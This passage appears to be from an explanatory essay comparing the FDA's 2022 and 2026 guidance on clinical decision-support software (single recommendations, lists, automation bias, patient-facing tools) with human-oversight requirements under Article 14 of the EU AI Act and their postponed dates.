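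| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| List of options, ranked or not | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| Single specific recommendation | Device | Still outside the exemption, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" |
| Risk score for a specific condition | Device | No general statement; the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for some long-term scores |
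| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth criteria | Fail the fourth; many of the examples cite the third as well |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion, as more likely with one output than with a list | Discussed under the fourth, without the comparison |

Lawyers disagree about how the FDA's guidance now treats software that gives a single recommendation. The law firm Cooley writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that such software can now be exempt. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) argue in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that it still fails the third criterion and that the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The wording of the guidance supports Gonzalez and Newberger. The practical result is the same for now, but the FDA could reverse that choice without any change in the statute.

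The FDA's 2026 guidance shortened and moved the discussion of automation bias, although the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the FDA removed it. The guidance still defines automation bias, distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act without a prompt, and warns that the bias grows when a decision is urgent. The FDA did drop its claim that one output is riskier than several. It therefore no longer gives its original reason for treating lists and single recommendations differently, although it still treats them differently.

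### One "clinically appropriate" option

The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and the law firm Covington points out that developers have no test for deciding when only one recommendation meets that standard. In practice, developers make the first judgment, guided mainly by the FDA's examples.

The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for strain on the heart. The FDA would regulate the same software if it used genetic data with no established relevance. It would also regulate a version that predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, because a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the estimate.

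Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance leaves the boundary between 24 hours and the long term unclear. Other examples clarify the boundary only slightly. The FDA would not enforce the rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, if doctors use the estimates for planning and shared decision-making. But it lists software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure as a device for urgent decisions, without specifying a time period.

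Regulation still allows urgent predictions, but it lets the FDA require evidence about the software itself when clinicians cannot be expected to check its advice. This is sensible, although Cooley observes that physicians make time-sensitive decisions throughout their practice, so the regulated category could be very large.

The second example is software that drafts a treatment plan, possibly including drugs, for a patient with cognitive impairment. It uses the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences, and a professional must review, revise and finalize the plan. The FDA would regulate it if it also analyzed brain scans.

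This example is hard to reconcile with the rule because it includes patient preferences. If preferences can change the plan, more than one plan must have been medically reasonable before they were considered. The FDA may mean that only one plan remains appropriate once the software has taken preferences into account. But then the software has weighed the trade-offs, and the professional reviewing the plan needs to know how much weight it gave to, for example, staying alert compared with sleeping better.

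A third example, closer to the knee case, is software that assigns people with chronic low back pain to a single recommended course, such as non-surgical care or referral to a spine surgeon. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for it. Patients referred to a surgeon can still decline surgery, but they may hear little about exercise, and those sent to non-surgical care may never hear the case for an operation. For many patients, either course could be reasonable.

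A stricter definition could treat an option as the only "clinically appropriate" one if it were at least as good as each alternative on every outcome that matters to patients, and better on at least one. An antibiotic that works better than the alternatives and is no more harmful would meet this test. Knee surgery for a fit patient would not, because exercise relieves pain less often but avoids the complications of surgery. A developer then could not use the exception to settle a preference-sensitive decision.

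### Does a list keep the judgment with the clinician?

The 2022 policy assumed that clinicians who see several options will use their own judgment to choose among them. This is a reasonable assumption, because a surgeon whose software shows surgery and exercise without ranking them still needs a reason to prefer one, and the patient's wishes are an obvious place to look. A list can also include an option that the clinician would not have raised. The Rapid City surgeon's patients would have benefited from a screen that showed breast-sparing surgery, especially if they could see the screen too.

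Experiments with single suggestions, such as the mammogram study, also support the worry about automation bias. A second plausible grade beside a wrong one might have made some of the radiologists look again, though the study did not test this. A rule about lists is also easy to apply, since counting the options on a screen takes a regulator much less work than judging whether a clinician can follow the reasons for one of them.

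Cooley notes, however, that in both versions the FDA supported its concern about automation bias with only one source, a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. Evidence that people follow a wrong suggestion does not show that they would do better with a list, and a list can fail to give the clinician more control in three ways.

One problem is that developers may pad lists with inferior options. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), critics of the 2022 policy said it forced developers to create artificial choices even where guidelines pointed to one best course. Suppose only one antibiotic suits a patient's infection, and the developer adds two inferior ones to make a list. The longer list gives clinicians no worthwhile new choice and no more real control over treatment. If they choose an inferior drug for 20 of every 1,000 patients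 (an invented figure), those patients get worse treatment. Some physicians in the sepsis study complained about a similar problem.

Suppose software recommends a knee replacement, and its developer adds "2. Exercise program" underneath. The output is now a prioritized list, which passes the third criterion under both versions of the guidance, even though the estimates and value weights are the same. The second line helps a patient who sees it and asks about exercise, but a busy surgeon who takes the first item is still following a recommendation.

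A list can also be harder to question than a single recommendation with clear reasons. If software recommends an antibiotic because the patient has not taken one recently, a doctor who knows that the patient finished a course abroad last week can see that the advice is wrong. A list of four antibiotics without reasons gives the doctor nothing to check. Giving reasons does not fully solve the problem, since explanations did not clearly protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. But the FDA's depression example already reflects the principle that a list without its basis is not enough.

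In both versions of the guidance, the FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion concern the basis for what the software shows, and do not require it to disclose which options it left out or why. A knee tool that listed surgery and injections but not exercise could explain both entries thoroughly and still be exempt, and the omission, unlike an override, would leave no record.

The fourth criterion is therefore a better guide than the third to how much judgment remains with the clinician, but a developer can satisfy it largely through labeling. A study could provide stronger evidence by giving clinicians the same cases with a padded list, a genuine list, or one recommendation with reasons, and including errors in all three. Researchers could then compare how often clinicians noticed the errors and how often they asked what the patient wanted.

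### Software for patients

The exemption covers only software for health care professionals. The FDA states that software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, such as a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out an insulin dose. Some patient software still avoids enforcement under other FDA policies. Earlier drafts of the decision-support guidance proposed more leniency for certain consumer tools, but Covington notes that the final versions of 2022 and 2026 did not include it. The 2026 guidance also has no specific policy on health chatbots.

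As a result, the same comparison of knee treatments could be exempt if sold to surgeons but a device if sold to patients. This seems backwards for a decision that depends on the patient's preferences. The usual justification is that patients are less able to check medical claims. The British chatbot experiment supports this, since its participants struggled to identify the correct conditions.

A patient decision aid combines estimates of each option's outcomes with the weight the patient gives those outcomes. Regulators have good reason to examine the estimates, which patients can rarely verify, but patients need no professional to review the weights they choose. The US exemption does not separate the two, because it depends on who uses the software, not on which step of the decision it supports.

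### Human oversight in the European Union

US law leaves some decision support unregulated, while the EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. That class includes AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body before sale. The classification does not depend on whether the software shows one option or several. Negotiators kept it when they revised the Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

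Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
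- intervene in its operation or stop it

Under this article, a single recommendation to operate on a knee is acceptable if the surgeon can understand it and disregard it. The power to disregard an output gives the surgeon formal control, and the requirements about understanding and automation bias go some way toward making that control effective. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital therefore has duties as well as the developer, which is not the case under the US criteria. Neither article sets a minimum time for considering an output.

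Article 14 also does little about missing options. A surgeon can disregard a list that omits exercise, but only after noticing the omission. The power to reverse an output is useful for a drug order that has not yet gone out, but much less so after an operation. And although the article's purpose includes protecting patients' health and rights, it gives its listed powers to the people overseeing the system, so patients do not get the power to change the value weights.

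These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but the law firm CMS reports that the EU has postponed the date to August 2, 2028. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas that the Act lists separately is December 2, 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect after its publication in July, contains the postponement and attributes it to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight bodies.

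Article 14 may not apply to medical devices in its present form. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices in Europe, explains that the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. But the July regulation lets the European Commission limit specific requirements where device law gives equivalent protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise device law, and Taylor Wessing expects the revision to make device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

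RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has backed a version of the revisions that largely keeps the Commission's text. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the revision moves AI requirements into device law, clinicians' protection will depend on whether the new rules keep both their ability to understand an output and their right to disregard it.
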